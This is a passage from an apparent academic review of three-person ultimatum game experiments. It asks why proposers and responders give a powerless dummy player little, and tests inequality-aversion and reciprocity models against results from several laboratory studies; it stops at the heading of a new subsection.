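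The cost of giving is easier to isolate. The three-person envy games of Bäker and colleagues have no fixed pot, so what the others receive doesn't come out of the proposer's money. With a fixed pot, one can hold the direct cost constant by comparing proposals that leave X with the same amount. An X who takes 6,000 of the 12,000 rand can divide the rest at no direct cost to himself. In the auction version, 19% of participants took 6,000 and gave Y more than Z, while only 4% took 6,000 and gave the others 3,000 each. This preference for Y can be explained by the responders accepting (6000, 5000, 1000) more often than (6000, 3000, 3000), but not by the direct cost of giving.

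Under the random rule, responders reversed this order, accepting (6000, 3000, 3000) 44% of the time and (6000, 5000, 1000) only 29%. Proposers who took 6,000 still tended to favour Y, but less strongly. 5% of participants took 6,000 and gave Y more than Z, while 3% took 6,000 and gave the other two equal shares. Z did better relative to Y when Z might turn out to hold the veto.

### How the dummy's share compares

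The table gives Z's average share as a percentage of the pot. For Goerg and colleagues, a range shows the lowest and highest averages across the proposers' locations.

| Study | Sample | Rounds | What Y saw | Z's minimum | Z's mean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Güth and van Damme, full information | Dutch students | 6 or 9 | All shares | 4% | About 8%, later rounds |
| Güth and van Damme, Z's share hidden | Dutch students | 6 or 9 | Own share | 4% | About 4%, later rounds |
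| Goerg and colleagues, Jena only | 27 students | 1 | Own share and Z's | 0% | 20% |
| Goerg and colleagues, three German cities | 108 students | 1 | Own share and Z's | 0% | 15–19% |
| Goerg and colleagues, three countries | 108 students | 1 | Own share and Z's | 0% | 16–23% |
| Piazolo, role auctioned | 1,138 people, mostly South African or German | 1 | All shares | 8% | 26% |
| Piazolo, role drawn afterwards | The same people | 1 | All shares | 8% | 32% |

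The proposals that Piazolo lists give Z an average of about 3,170 rand, or 26%, but he reports an average of 3,685 rand, or 31%.

The most reliable comparisons are between conditions that the same people faced. For example, half of the Dutch proposers played both with Z's share hidden and with it visible. The change in Piazolo's experiment is almost as clear, although his participants always answered the auction version first.

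The gap between 8% in the Netherlands and 15% or more everywhere else is harder to explain. Neither the difference between students and the public nor the minimum share can explain it alone, because Goerg and colleagues also studied students in laboratories, with a minimum share of zero. The Dutch players had several rounds of practice and a fine scale of possible demands, whereas the others decided once and chose from a short menu. None of these experiments varied practice and the menu separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. One way to find out would be to run the newspaper version for nine rounds.

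## Explanations of why the dummy gets little

The proposer (X) and the responder (Y) may give the dummy (Z) little because they don't care about her, or because they care but give more weight to something else. Economists have proposed several theories of what bargainers want, and most are precise enough to check against a single proposal. This section uses (75, 40, 5), which is close to the average late proposal in Güth and van Damme's experiment when Z's share was hidden, but assumes that Y can see all three shares. For each theory, it considers whether Y has a reason to reject the proposal and whether X would give Z more if he didn't have to worry about Y rejecting it.

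### Fear of rejection

In the simplest explanation, X cares only about his own money but thinks that Y might reject. He picks the proposal that maximises

x · q(y, z),

where q(y, z) is the probability that Y accepts. He gives up a point only if doing so raises q by enough to pay for it. If he thinks that Y looks only at her own share, he gives Z the minimum. If he thinks that Y also looks at Z's share, he may give Z a little more. This fits the fall in Z's share from about 10 points to 5 when Y could no longer see it.

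But this explanation is incomplete, because a Y who also cares only about money accepts every proposal, including (75, 40, 5). X risks rejection only if some responders care about more than money, so a full explanation must also describe those responders.

### A third of the money is enough

In ERC, Bolton and Ockenfels's model, Y cares about her own money and her own fraction of the total:

U = v(y, σ), where σ = y / (x + y + z).

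If everyone gets nothing, the model sets σ at 1/3. For a given fraction, Y likes more money, or at least does not mind it. For a given amount of money, she is happiest when her fraction is exactly one third, and less happy the further it is from one third in either direction.

If Y accepts (75, 40, 5), she gets 40 points and exactly a third of the total. If she rejects, she gets no points, but her fraction in the model is still a third. Her relative standing is ideal in both cases, so she accepts to get the 40 points.

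Y neglects Z in the strict sense, because Z's share cannot affect her answer. The pot is fixed at 120, so Y's fraction depends only on y, and she is equally happy with (75, 40, 5), (40, 40, 40) and (5, 40, 75). X likewise cares only about x and his own fraction. He gives Y enough to get her agreement because she has a veto and Z does not, but he otherwise has no preference about how the other two divide the rest.

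Bolton and Ockenfels (1998) applied the model to Güth and van Damme's game in *Strategy and Equity* and argued that the results support it. Kagel and Wolfe (2000) summarise the argument in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*. Responders in the three-person game never rejected offers of a third or more, whereas responders in two-person games often reject offers below 40%. We would expect this if people compare their share with an equal split among everyone present. Bolton and Ockenfels also cited Z's small share and the lack of rejections on her behalf.

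ERC also explains why hiding Z's share from Y made so little difference to how often Y rejected offers. It less easily explains why X gave Z 5 more points when Y could see Z's share. According to ERC, Y would not have rewarded X for those extra points, so X must have misjudged Y.

Other evidence against ERC is stronger. In Piazolo's experiment, 96% of participants would have accepted (4000, 4000, 4000) as Y, but only 48% would have accepted (6000, 4000, 2000). Y gets 4,000 rand and a third of the total in both cases, so ERC predicts no difference. Charness and Rabin asked people to choose between (575, 575, 575) and (900, 300, 600), where the chooser got the last amount. Both options give the chooser a third of the total, so an ERC player should take the 600. But *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt 2001) reports that 54% took the 575.

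### Comparing oneself with each player

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose a different kind of inequality aversion. Their players compare themselves with each of the others separately, and dislike both being behind and being ahead. With three players, Y's utility is

U = y − (α/2)[max(x − y, 0) + max(z − y, 0)] − (β/2)[max(y − x, 0) + max(y − z, 0)].

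The parameter α measures how much a player minds having less than someone else, and β how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. They divide by the number of other players, here 2, so that a larger group does not automatically make inequality matter more.

At (75, 40, 5), Y is 35 points behind X and 35 ahead of Z. Accepting gives her

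40 − (α/2)(35) − (β/2)(35) = 40 − 17.5(α + β).

If she rejects, everyone gets nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects only if α + β exceeds 40/17.5, or about 2.29. Since β is below 1, her α would have to be at least 1.29.

Few people are that averse to inequality, by Fehr and Schmidt's estimates. To fit the results of two-person ultimatum games, they chose a rough distribution of types in which 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4, while nobody has a β above 0.6. Only the 10% with an α of 4 would reject (75, 40, 5). They would reject it even if their β were 0, because X gets so much more than they do.

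In their 2001 reply to Bolton and Ockenfels, Fehr and Schmidt called it premature to conclude from the Dutch results that players ignore the dummy. To show this, they considered a proposal that gives X and Y the same amount and Z less. At (55, 55, 10), for example, Y's utility from accepting is 55 − 22.5β, which is positive for any β the model allows, so even a Y who strongly dislikes being richer than Z would accept. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, agree that the Dutch results contradict the Fehr-Schmidt model only if its parameters are high.

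I think the reply succeeds, though the example makes it look easier than it is. The example gives X and Y equal shares, which removes α from the calculation, but proposers in the experiment kept nearly twice what they gave Y. If all the proposals under full information had looked like the average of roughly (70, 40, 10), responders with an α of 4 would have rejected them, and about 11 of the 108 proposals in the cycle mode would have failed instead of one. This counts slightly against the rough distribution but doesn't refute the model, especially as only 36 people made those 108 decisions.

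The formula also shows why a responder who reacts to Z's share may not care about Z. If X gives Z one more point from his own share, Y's utility rises by (α + β)/2. The β/2 comes from her being less far ahead of Z, and the α/2 from her being less far behind X. A Y with an α of 4 and a β of 0 has no concern for Z, yet she rejects (75, 40, 5), which is worth −30 to her, and accepts (55, 40, 25), which is worth 10. An experimenter who saw only these two decisions might think she rejected the first offer for Z's sake.

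### What a lone proposer would give

Suppose now that X decides alone, so he has no rejection to fear, and that Y's share is fixed at 40. Would a Fehr-Schmidt proposer give Z anything beyond the minimum? While both of the others earn less than he does, his utility is

U = x − (β/2)[(x − y) + (x − z)].

If he gives Z one more point, three things change:

- He has one point less, which lowers his utility by 1.
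- His lead over Y shrinks by 1, which raises it by β/2.
- His lead over Z shrinks by 2, because he loses a point and she gains one, which raises it by β.

The total change is −1 + 1.5β. He gives Z the point only if β exceeds 2/3.

In a two-person dictator game, giving up a point narrows the only gap by 2, and that gap has the full weight β. The giver's utility changes by −1 + 2β, so giving is worthwhile if β is above 1/2. Someone with a β between 1/2 and 2/3 would therefore share equally with a single recipient but leave Z with the minimum in the three-person game. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40% of people have a β of 0.6, which is in that range, and nobody has a higher one. With this distribution, no one would give Z anything extra, even though nobody in the model dislikes her.

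Fehr and Schmidt accordingly say that a proposer would look after Z only if β were implausibly high. But the ultimatum results do not establish this, because given their distribution of responders, every proposer with a β above 0.5 offers an equal split in the two-person game. A β of 0.7 would have fitted those results as well as their 0.6, and would have led the same 40% of people to give to Z.

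Under the linear formula, giving is also all or nothing. With Y's share at 40, a lone proposer whose β exceeds 2/3 keeps giving until everyone has 40, and one whose β is lower gives only the minimum. An average of 10 points for Z could still arise if one proposer in seven gave 40 and the rest gave 5. Fehr and Schmidt admit that the linear version is too extreme for dictator games, where many people give something but less than half. They suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the lead, which allows for intermediate gifts.

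Y does much better than Z, even though X compares himself with both, because Y has a veto. With a pot of 120, an X who is ahead of both others has a utility of 60β + (1 − 1.5β)x, where x is his own share, so he doesn't care how they divide the rest. But he needs Y's agreement. At (75, 40, 5), giving a point to Y raises her utility by 1 + α − β/2, while giving it to Z raises Y's utility by only (α + β)/2. For a Y with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, these come to 1.7 and 0.8, so giving Y the point raises her utility about twice as much. Fehr-Schmidt players therefore treat Z much as ERC players do, even though they would prefer her to have more.

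### Caring about the total and the worst-off

Charness and Rabin proposed that people care about the total payoff and about whoever has least, besides caring about their own money. For Y,

U = (1 − γ)y + γ[δ · min(x, y, z) + (1 − δ)(x + y + z)].

Here γ is the weight she puts on the social goal as opposed to her own money, and δ is the weight the goal puts on the worst-off player as opposed to the total.

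Accepting (75, 40, 5) gives Y a utility of 40(1 − γ) + γ[5δ + 120(1 − δ)], which is always positive. With γ and δ both at 0.5, this is 51.25. Rejecting gives her 0, so she accepts whatever her γ and δ are. Rejection would waste all 120 points, including Z's 5, so even someone who cared only about the worst-off player would accept.

This theory has more difficulty explaining X's proposals. If he moves a point from himself to Z, his utility changes by −1 + γ(1 + δ), so he does it only if he puts a lot of weight on the social goal. When δ is 0.5, for example, γ must exceed 2/3. But if he moves a point from Y to Z, his own share and the total stay the same, and the worst-off player gains. If X wanted to keep 75 points and had any concern for the worst-off, he would therefore split the rest as evenly as the rules allow, by proposing (75, 25, 20) or (75, 20, 25). He could do so without risk if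 all responders were as Charness and Rabin describe. Proposers actually gave Y about 40 points and Z about 5, so they must have expected some responders to be less forgiving.

In a fuller version of Charness and Rabin's model, players give less weight to someone who behaves badly, and may even want to hurt him. A greedy X can therefore lose Y's goodwill. Z has no move, so she cannot misbehave and keeps her full weight in Y's utility. But Y still cannot punish X without taking away Z's points.

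Engelmann and Strobel found independent evidence that people have such concerns. They asked economics students at a Berlin university to choose among three divisions of money, usually with the chooser's own payoff held constant. Both the total payoff and the smallest payoff clearly affected the choices. The Fehr-Schmidt model generally predicted the choices better than ERC, but it did very poorly where it implied taking money from the poorest person to take more from the richest.

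The students' field of study may matter. In one of these choices, the chooser had the lowest payoff and could shrink the richest person's lead only by reducing the total. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) describe a repetition with 458 people, in which 56% of the economists but only 28% of the others chose the option with the largest total. Most of the Dutch students were economists, so a reluctance to waste 120 points may have stopped some of them from rejecting. That reluctance can't explain why X gave Z so little, because the total is 120 however X divides it.

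### Kindness and the player who cannot show it

In theories of reciprocity, people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are not. Rabin's model of 1993 measures X's kindness to Y by comparing what he gives her with what he could have given her:

f = (y − y_fair) / (y_high − y_low).

Here y_high and y_low are the most and least that X could have given Y, and y_fair is the average of the two. If X could not affect Y's payoff, y_high equals y_low, and Rabin sets f at 0. Y's utility is her money plus f · (1 + g), where g is her kindness to X, measured in the same way. When f is negative, she gains utility from being unkind in return.

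X could have given Y anything from 5 to 110 points, so the fair amount is 57.5. If he offers (75, 40, 5), his kindness is (40 − 57.5)/105, or −1/6, which makes him slightly unkind. If Y accepts, her kindness to X is 0 and her utility is 40 − 1/6. If she rejects, her kindness is −1 and her utility is 0. She accepts, because her resentment takes only a sixth of a point from the 40 she earns. Fehr and Schmidt object that kindness has no unit in this formula and matters less as the sums grow. Later versions measure kindness in money, so an unkind offer can be worth rejecting even when the stakes are high.

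In all these versions, Z cannot change what anyone gets, so her kindness is 0. As Bereby-Meyer and Niederle point out in *Fairness in bargaining*, her payoff therefore enters neither X's utility nor Y's. The theory leaves out her interests because she has no leverage. In Charness and Rabin's fuller model, the same lack of leverage helps her, because her payoff keeps its weight unless she does something wrong, which she has no power to do.

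Pure reciprocity fits the small amounts that proposers gave Z when Y could not see them. But it also implies that nobody gives in a dictator game, where the recipient has no chance to be kind either, and many people do give. Kagel and Wolfe think this is less of a problem than most do. They cite an experiment in which dictators gave far less once they had an additional option, and they see Z's small share as further evidence that giving to powerless players is fragile. Falk and Fischbacher combined reciprocity with a dislike of inequality. In their model, a gap in payoffs matters most when the other player could have changed it, but it still matters a little when she is a dummy.

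### Comparing oneself only with the proposer

One can also keep the Fehr-Schmidt formula and drop Z from it. If Y compares herself with X alone, her utility is

U = y − α · max(x − y, 0) − β · max(y − x, 0).

At (75, 40, 5) this is 40 − 35α, so she rejects if α exceeds about 1.14. This threshold is lower than before because her gap with X now counts in full instead of by half.

Fehr and Schmidt allowed for this in their original paper, where they called the relevant reference group "ultimately an empirical question" and assumed only for laboratory games that it consists of all the players. In their survey they add that A is probably a relevant comparison for B if A can noticeably affect B's payoff. X can noticeably affect Y's payoff, but Z cannot.

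Kagel and Wolfe consider letting players compare themselves with only some of the others, because their responders paid little attention to what the third player would get after a rejection. They find this repair unattractive because if researchers have to decide afresh for each game who counts, they can fit almost any result, and the theory loses the generality and simplicity that made it worth having. Bereby-Meyer and Niederle add that such a theory is no longer purely about outcomes. In a purely distributional theory, Y would not mind if X and Z swapped payoffs. ERC, the full Fehr-Schmidt formula and the basic Charness-Rabin formula all rate (75, 40, 5) and (5, 40, 75) equally for Y, where payoffs are listed in the order X, Y, Z. If Y compares herself only with X, the Fehr-Schmidt values become 40 − 35α and 40 − 35β, so it matters to her who the rich player is.

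With this repair, ERC also no longer explains the result it explained best, which is that the Dutch responders settled for a smaller share than responders typically get in two-person games. Z's presence seems to have lowered the share Y thought she was due, which would be odd if Y left Z out of the comparison.

### Indifference or weak concern

The table shows what each theory implies for Y at (75, 40, 5). The last column covers the case where the experimenter adds a point to Z's share and leaves the other two unchanged.

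| Theory | Y's answer | Effect on Y of an extra point for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | Accepts | None |
| ERC | Accepts | Slightly bad, as her fraction falls below a third |
| Fehr-Schmidt, all players | Rejects if α + β > 2.29 | Gain of β/2 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, X only | Rejects if α > 1.14 | None |
| Charness-Rabin, basic version | Accepts | Gain of γ |
| Rabin's reciprocity | Accepts | None |

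Only the full Fehr-Schmidt model and the Charness-Rabin model include concern for Z. In both, Y would like Z to have more but has no good way to make that happen, since by vetoing she would lose 40 points and leave Z with nothing. Under the other theories Y has no such wish, and an ERC responder may even resent Z's gain.

Güth and van Damme's game cannot distinguish the two attitudes, because the pot is fixed and any point that Z gains at a given y comes from X. Third-party punishment has a similar ambiguity. In Fehr and Fischbacher's version, one player divided 100 units with a dummy, and an observer with 50 units of her own could take three units away from him for each one she spent. About 60% of observers punished. Fehr and Schmidt take this as a sign that many people care about inequality among others. The punishment does count against ERC, because an observer who does nothing already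 has a third of the money. But when the dummy gets nothing, spending one unit changes a Fehr-Schmidt observer's utility by −1 + α + β/2, so anyone with an α above 1 would punish out of envy alone.

A cleaner test would let Y choose between (75, 40, 5) and (75, 40, 35), with the experimenter paying for the extra 30 points. A Y who is indifferent to Z has no reason to prefer either. A Fehr-Schmidt or Charness-Rabin responder with any concern for Z picks the option that gives Z 35, and an ERC responder picks the one that gives Z 5, to keep her own share of the total at a third. The experimenter could then lower Y's payoff in the generous option point by point to measure how much Y will give up for Z's gain.

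Another approach is to pay Z some amount k if Y rejects, as Kagel and Wolfe did, so that rejection no longer hurts Z. Rejecting then gives a Fehr-Schmidt responder a utility of −(α/2)k, because Y gets less than Z, and gives a Charness-Rabin responder γ(1 − δ)k, because some money is still paid out. A larger k should make the Fehr-Schmidt responder less willing to reject and the Charness-Rabin responder more willing, while a Y who ignores Z should give the same answer whatever k is.

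## Whether responders will refuse a deal for a third person's sake

In Güth and van Damme's game, a responder (Y) who rejects an offer also takes away the dummy's (Z's) money, so her acceptance is weak evidence of whether she cares what Z gets. Several later experiments changed what happens to Z when Y rejects. In some of them Z gains, in others Z loses more than in the original game, and in one Y can choose whether the proposer (X) or Z loses money. If responders cared much about Z, these changes should affect how often they reject.

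### Paying the third player after a rejection

Kagel and Wolfe had X divide $15 among himself and two other players, each of whom had to get at least 10 cents. After X made his offer, a random draw decided which of the two was Y, who could accept or reject it, and which was Z. X therefore could not win Y's agreement by giving her more and Z less, and 71% of offers gave the two the same amount. If Y rejected the offer, she and X got nothing, while Z got a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. Each session had 27 or 30 players, mostly students in Pittsburgh, and lasted ten rounds.

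Suppose X offers (9, 3, 3). With no prize, Y's rejection costs Z $3. With the $12 prize, it costs Y $3 but leaves Z $9 better off. Y would then reject, even if she felt no anger at X, if she valued a dollar for Z at more than a third of a dollar for herself.

The inequality-aversion models predict the opposite, because a prize for Z puts Y further behind if she rejects. In ERC, any prize should stop Y from rejecting. She gets no money from a rejection either way, but the model assigns her an equal share when nobody gets anything and a share of zero when Z gets a prize. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the size of the prize matters. Accepting (9, 3, 3) is worth 3 − 3α to Y, and rejecting is worth −(α/2)k, where k is the prize. She rejects if α is above 1 with no prize, above 1.2 with a $1 prize and above 2 with a $3 prize, and she never rejects once the prize reaches $6.

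Responders did not behave as either model predicts. They rejected 21% of offers when there was no prize and 22% when the prize was $12. The Fehr-Schmidt model rules out a rejection in 193 of the 200 decisions with the $12 prize, yet responders rejected 39 of those 193 offers (20%).

These overall rates hide a difference in what responders were offered. The table groups Kagel and Wolfe's results by the amount offered to Y.

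| Offer to Y | No prize | $1 prize | $3 prize | $12 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2.75 | 19 of 24 rejected (79%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 18 of 31 (58%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| $2.75 to $4.24 | 19 of 55 (35%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 23 of 115 (20%) |
| $4.25 or more | 3 of 121 (2%) | 0 of 53 | 1 of 49 (2%) | 0 of 59 |
| All offers | 41 of 200 (21%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 33 of 180 (18%) | 43 of 200 (22%) |

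Proposers happened to be more generous in the session without a prize, where 121 of the 200 offers were at least $4.25, compared with 59 of 200 in the $12 session. Among middling offers, responders rejected 35% without a prize and 14 to 20% with one. This looks like weak support for inequality aversion. The apparent effect should grow with the prize but does not, and Kagel and Wolfe found that it was only marginally significant in one statistical model and disappeared in a simpler one. Each session had only about 20 responders, so a few stubborn people could have produced it.

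Nothing in the table suggests that responders rejected offers in order to help Z. If they had, they would have rejected most often when the prize was $12. But they rejected 15 of 53 offers of around $3 (28%) when the prize was $12, and 7 of 15 (47%) when there was no prize.

Kagel and Wolfe think that responders may have compared themselves only with X. Another explanation they consider is that responders cared about X's intentions. Responders would then resent a gap in payoffs that he chose to create, but would not mind one that arose because they rejected his offer.

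### Making the third player pay

In a second experiment, Kagel and Wolfe made Z lose $10 if Y rejected. They thought that a responder might ignore a windfall for Z but hesitate to hurt an innocent person. They gave everyone $15 at the start so that Z could pay, and they worded the instructions to stress Z's loss. If Y rejected (9, 3, 3), Z now ended up $13 worse off than if Y had accepted.

Responders rejected 14% of offers, compared with 15 to 22% in the sessions of the first experiment. After allowing for differences in the offers, Kagel and Wolfe found no significant effect. Responders still rejected half of the offers of around $3.

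This is weaker evidence than the result with the $12 prize. Just 14 of the session's 21 players made decisions as responders, so only a large effect would have shown up. Kagel and Wolfe also point out that a responder might regret Z's loss but be angry enough with X to reject anyway. Responders may therefore have had Z in mind, but the unchanged rejection rates show that for many of them, a $10 loss for a bystander did not outweigh the wish to punish a low offer.

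### The same payoffs with different owners

In *Fairness in bargaining*, Bereby-Meyer and Niederle designed pairs of games that offer Y the same sets of payoffs but change who gets them. Ninety people played at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In every game, X divided $10 between two of the three players in whole dollars, giving each of the two at least $1.

In the third-party version, X divides the money between himself and Y. If Y rejects, Z gets a rejection payoff of $0, $5 or $10. In the proposer version, X divides the money between Y and Z, and X himself gets the rejection payoff. Here are the outcomes, in the order X, Y, Z, when Y is offered $2 and the rejection payoff is $10:

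| Version | Y accepts | Y rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party | (8, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 10) |
| Proposer | (0, 2, 8) | (10, 0, 0) |

In both versions, Y chooses between getting $2 while one of the others gets $8, and getting nothing while one of the others gets $10. ERC, the full Fehr-Schmidt model and the basic Charness-Rabin model all imply that she makes the same choice in both, because the only difference is that X and Z swap payoffs.

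Responders rejected significantly more often in the third-party version at all three rejection payoffs. They treated a low offer differently when the person making it also profited from it. In the third-party version, an X who offers $2 keeps $8, and Y can take it away from him. In the proposer version, X keeps nothing, and with a rejection payoff of $5 or $10 he earns money only if Y rejects.

Y thus had two reasons to accept in the proposer version: X had not been greedy, and rejecting would reward him. The second reason disappears in the games with a rejection payoff of $0, because X gets nothing whether Y accepts or rejects. In those games, the estimated difference between the versions was about a third as large and barely significant. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from responders' reluctance to reward X.

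When proposers stood to gain $5 or $10 from a rejection, more than half of their offers gave Y just $1 and Z $9. They presumably hoped that Y would be offended and reject. Y accepted most of these offers, so Z usually got the $9 even though the plan wasn't meant to benefit her. When proposers had nothing to gain from a rejection, only 19% of offers gave Y $1, and 42% split the money equally between Y and Z.

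The third-party game with the $10 payoff is the most informative test of whether Y will act for Z, because Z gets nothing if Y accepts a deal and the whole $10 if Y rejects it. Yet responders were no more likely to reject than when the rejection payoff was $0 and the money disappeared. They also rejected less often the more they themselves were offered, although every accepted deal left Z with nothing.

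Responders rejected more often when Z's payoff was $5 than when it was $0 or $10. A wish to help Z doesn't easily explain this, because she had more to gain when the payoff was $10. Everyone played the $10 games first, then the $0 games and then the $5 games, so the extra rejections may have come from experience or growing irritation.

One result shows that Y does not compare herself only with X. In the proposer version with a rejection payoff of $0, a rejection cannot change X's earnings. It takes money only from Y and from Z, who has done nothing. A responder who compared herself with X alone would accept every offer, but some rejected, and they did so more often than when X would have gained $5 or $10. They may have envied Z, or they may have wanted to protest against X's offer even though he would not learn of their decision.

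### When the other player also has a veto

The experiment by Riedl and Výrašteková gives more detail about individual responders. They had 22 proposers and 44 responders in Vienna, who played in groups with two responders each. A proposal could fail if either responder rejected it. Each responder marked every division of 3,000 points, worth about $20, that she would accept. She did this under three rules for what her rejection would do to the other responder:

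- The other responder also gets nothing.
- The other responder keeps what X offered her.
- The other responder keeps what X offered her and also receives the share that the rejecting responder gave up.

X gets nothing after a rejection under any of these rules, and the rejecting responder loses her own share.

The half of the responders who reacted to the other responder's share did so in different ways. When a rejection would leave the other responder with nothing, 10 of the 44 were protective, meaning they accepted less for themselves if the other got more, and 5 were spiteful, meaning they demanded more. When a rejection would instead enrich the other responder, 4 were protective and 8 were spiteful. Across all 44 responders, the average share of possible offers accepted rose from 55% to 63%.

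Someone who wanted the other responder to have more money should have been more willing to reject when a rejection would benefit the other responder. Instead, responders became less willing to reject. This casts doubt on how protective the 10 responders were. Because the pot was fixed, some may have objected to X's large share without having any particular concern for the other player.

Riedl and Výrašteková suggest another reason for the higher acceptance rate. A responder who rejects under the last rule has to hand over a share that she already thinks of as hers, and people dislike giving up what they feel they own. The researchers dismiss the idea that each responder was leaving the other to punish X. That would have raised acceptance as soon as a rejection stopped hurting the other responder, but acceptance averaged 55% under both of the first two rules. However, the responders always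 met the rules in the same order, so practice may also have contributed.

These results do not carry over directly to the dummy, because the other responder has a veto. She can punish X herself, so a person who would reject a deal for the sake of someone helpless might reasonably leave that to her. She is also Y's equal in the game, which may make envy more likely. Proposers treated her differently from a dummy, giving the two responders equal amounts in 60 of their 66 proposals.

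### Leaving a player out altogether

In *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, Okada and Riedl (1999) let bargainers exclude one of the three players. A coalition of two had between 6.7% and 30% less money to divide than a coalition of all three, and the player left out got nothing.

Two players might still prefer the smaller pot because each can get a larger share. In an invented example, three players who share 100 points equally get 33 each, while two who share 90 equally get 45 each. The two insiders gain about 12 points each, the outsider loses 33, and 10 points are wasted. In the later journal version, Riedl and Okada report that players chose inefficient and unfair coalitions in a large majority of cases when these had a relatively high value. Up to a third of the participants were left with nothing, which is the maximum possible because a group of three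 can leave out only one person.

The responder whom X had included could have punished him for the exclusion by rejecting his offer, but according to Riedl and Výrašteková, responders did not do this. They were willing to punish unfair offers made to themselves, so they were not only trying to earn as much as they could. But here, too, a rejection could not have brought the excluded player back in. The responder would have lost her own share, and the excluded player would still have received nothing.

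Proposers do not always leave out a player whose agreement they don't need. In *Ultimata Bargaining*, Breitmoser and Tan (2011) had two players each demand a share of 24 euros from a proposer, who needed to satisfy only one of them. Proposers typically met the lower demand but also gave something to the other player. Giving to that player did not reduce the total, however, whereas in Okada and Riedl's game X had to choose between an inclusive coalition and one that might pay him more.

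### Choosing who pays for a rejection

Pfister and Böhm (2012), in *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, gave Y two ways to reject. She could cancel X's share and let Z keep hers, or cancel Z's share and let X keep his. She lost her own share either way. The first option let Y punish X without hurting Z.

In the first of two studies, 127 students imagined being Y and responded to six ways of dividing 100 euros. They accepted 46% of the offers, rejected 50% at X's expense and rejected 4% at Z's. In the second study, 118 students each responded to one division of 20 euros for real money, although the proposer was fictitious. Seventy-nine accepted, and the 39 who rejected all did so at X's expense.

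Responders envied Z when she got more than they did, but it was their anger at X, not their envy, that predicted whether they rejected the offer. Pfister and Böhm suggest that responders did not hold Z responsible for the division, or that they thought envy was an unacceptable reason to act.

Students seemed more willing to accept an offer when Z got as much as they did. In the first study, when Y was offered 20 euros, about 60% accepted if Z got 1 euro and 85% if Z also got 20. They also rated the second offer as fairer. In the second study, students offered 5 euros also accepted less often when Z got 1 than when Z got 5. But whenever Z got less, X got more. In the first study, X kept 79 euros when Z got 1 and 60 when Z got 20, so the students may have been angry about how much X kept rather than how little Z got.

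Another comparison holds X's share constant at 79 euros. Most students accepted when Y got 20 euros and Z got 1, but most rejected when Y got 1 and Z got 20. They accepted only about 16% of the offers that gave them 1 euro, whatever Z received.

The researchers asked about anger and envy but not about sympathy, so they could not tell whether any of the rejections came from concern for Z. The game also gave Y no way to raise Z's share, so it cannot show how much people would do to help Z. It does show that people rarely attack an innocent third player, even one they envy.

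### What the brain recordings add

Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues (2012), in *Do we care about the powerless third?*, recorded responders' electrical brain activity while showing them offers in the three-person game. They looked at the medial frontal negativity, a dip in this activity that appears about a quarter of a second after people see an outcome and is usually deeper when the outcome is bad. Because the dip comes so early, it may show how people react before they have had time to think about what would be proper.

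The responders' signals differed between offers that were fair to them and offers that were not, but mostly did not depend on Z's share. The one exception was that when Y got little, the dip was deeper if Z got a fair share than if Z also got little. This looks like envy. Resentment of X's share can't explain it, because X kept less when Z was treated fairly.

The researchers only simulated Z's presence in this study. In a follow-up, *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013), Alexopoulos and colleagues seated a real Z opposite Y and recorded both players. They tested 36 students in pairs of strangers, who introduced themselves before playing. The responders' dip was now deeper when both players got little, as if they preferred an offer that was fair to at least one of them. The dummies' dip was deeper when Y was treated fairly than when she was not.

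Meeting Z may therefore have turned the responders' envy into something closer to goodwill. But X kept the most when he gave both others little, so the new pattern could also be a reaction to his greed. Neither pattern shows what responders would do for Z. The researchers did not relate the signal to decisions in the follow-up, because responders' acceptance rates varied too little.

### Whether the veto is simply a poor tool

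Some of these experiments may be a poor test of whether responders care about Z, because a responder who does care has no reason to use a veto that cannot help her. This is a good objection to Güth and van Damme's original game, and it also applies to Okada and Riedl's. It is less convincing where a rejection gives the third player more money. With Kagel and Wolfe's $12 prize, Y could usually give Z far more by rejecting than Y gave up, and in Bereby-Meyer and Niederle's game Y could give Z the whole $10. Responders did not reject more often in either case, so the amount Z stood to gain had no noticeable effect on their decisions.

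Still, even these vetoes could not produce a fair result, because they replaced a division that favoured X with one that gave everything to Z and nothing to Y. A responder who wanted Z to be treated fairly, rather than to get as much money as possible, would have had little reason to veto. Since most of Kagel and Wolfe's proposers offered Y and Z the same amount, responders also seldom saw an offer that was good for themselves but bad for Z.

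People do act for others when they have a better way to help. In *The effect of altruistic tendency on fairness in third-party punishment* (2015), onlookers who had 50 yuan each could spend 15 to make an unfair division between two other people fair. Most did, although this left them with less than either of the other two. Their position was easier than Y's in some ways. They had money from the start, X had not made them an offer they could resent, and the 15 yuan bought exactly the result they wanted.

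Some responders in Goerg and colleagues' and Piazolo's experiments turned down offers that gave Z little, although their veto could not help her. They were refusing to be part of a lopsided deal. Hardly anyone, however, seems to have rejected an offer because doing so would make Z better off, which is the motive the consolation prizes tested.

The evidence therefore suggests that responders mostly use a veto to punish offers that are bad for themselves, and that what a rejection would do to a third person rarely changes their minds. Some responders may well care about her and lack a good way to show it, but their concern doesn't protect her from a selfish proposer if they never act on it.

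## When two people must agree on a third person's share

In the experiments described so far, responders could refuse an offer but could not ask for more on behalf of the dummy (Z). Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, studied two bargainers who could both make offers. Either could propose a larger share for Z, but she got it only if the other bargainer agreed.

### Two minutes to divide 72 points

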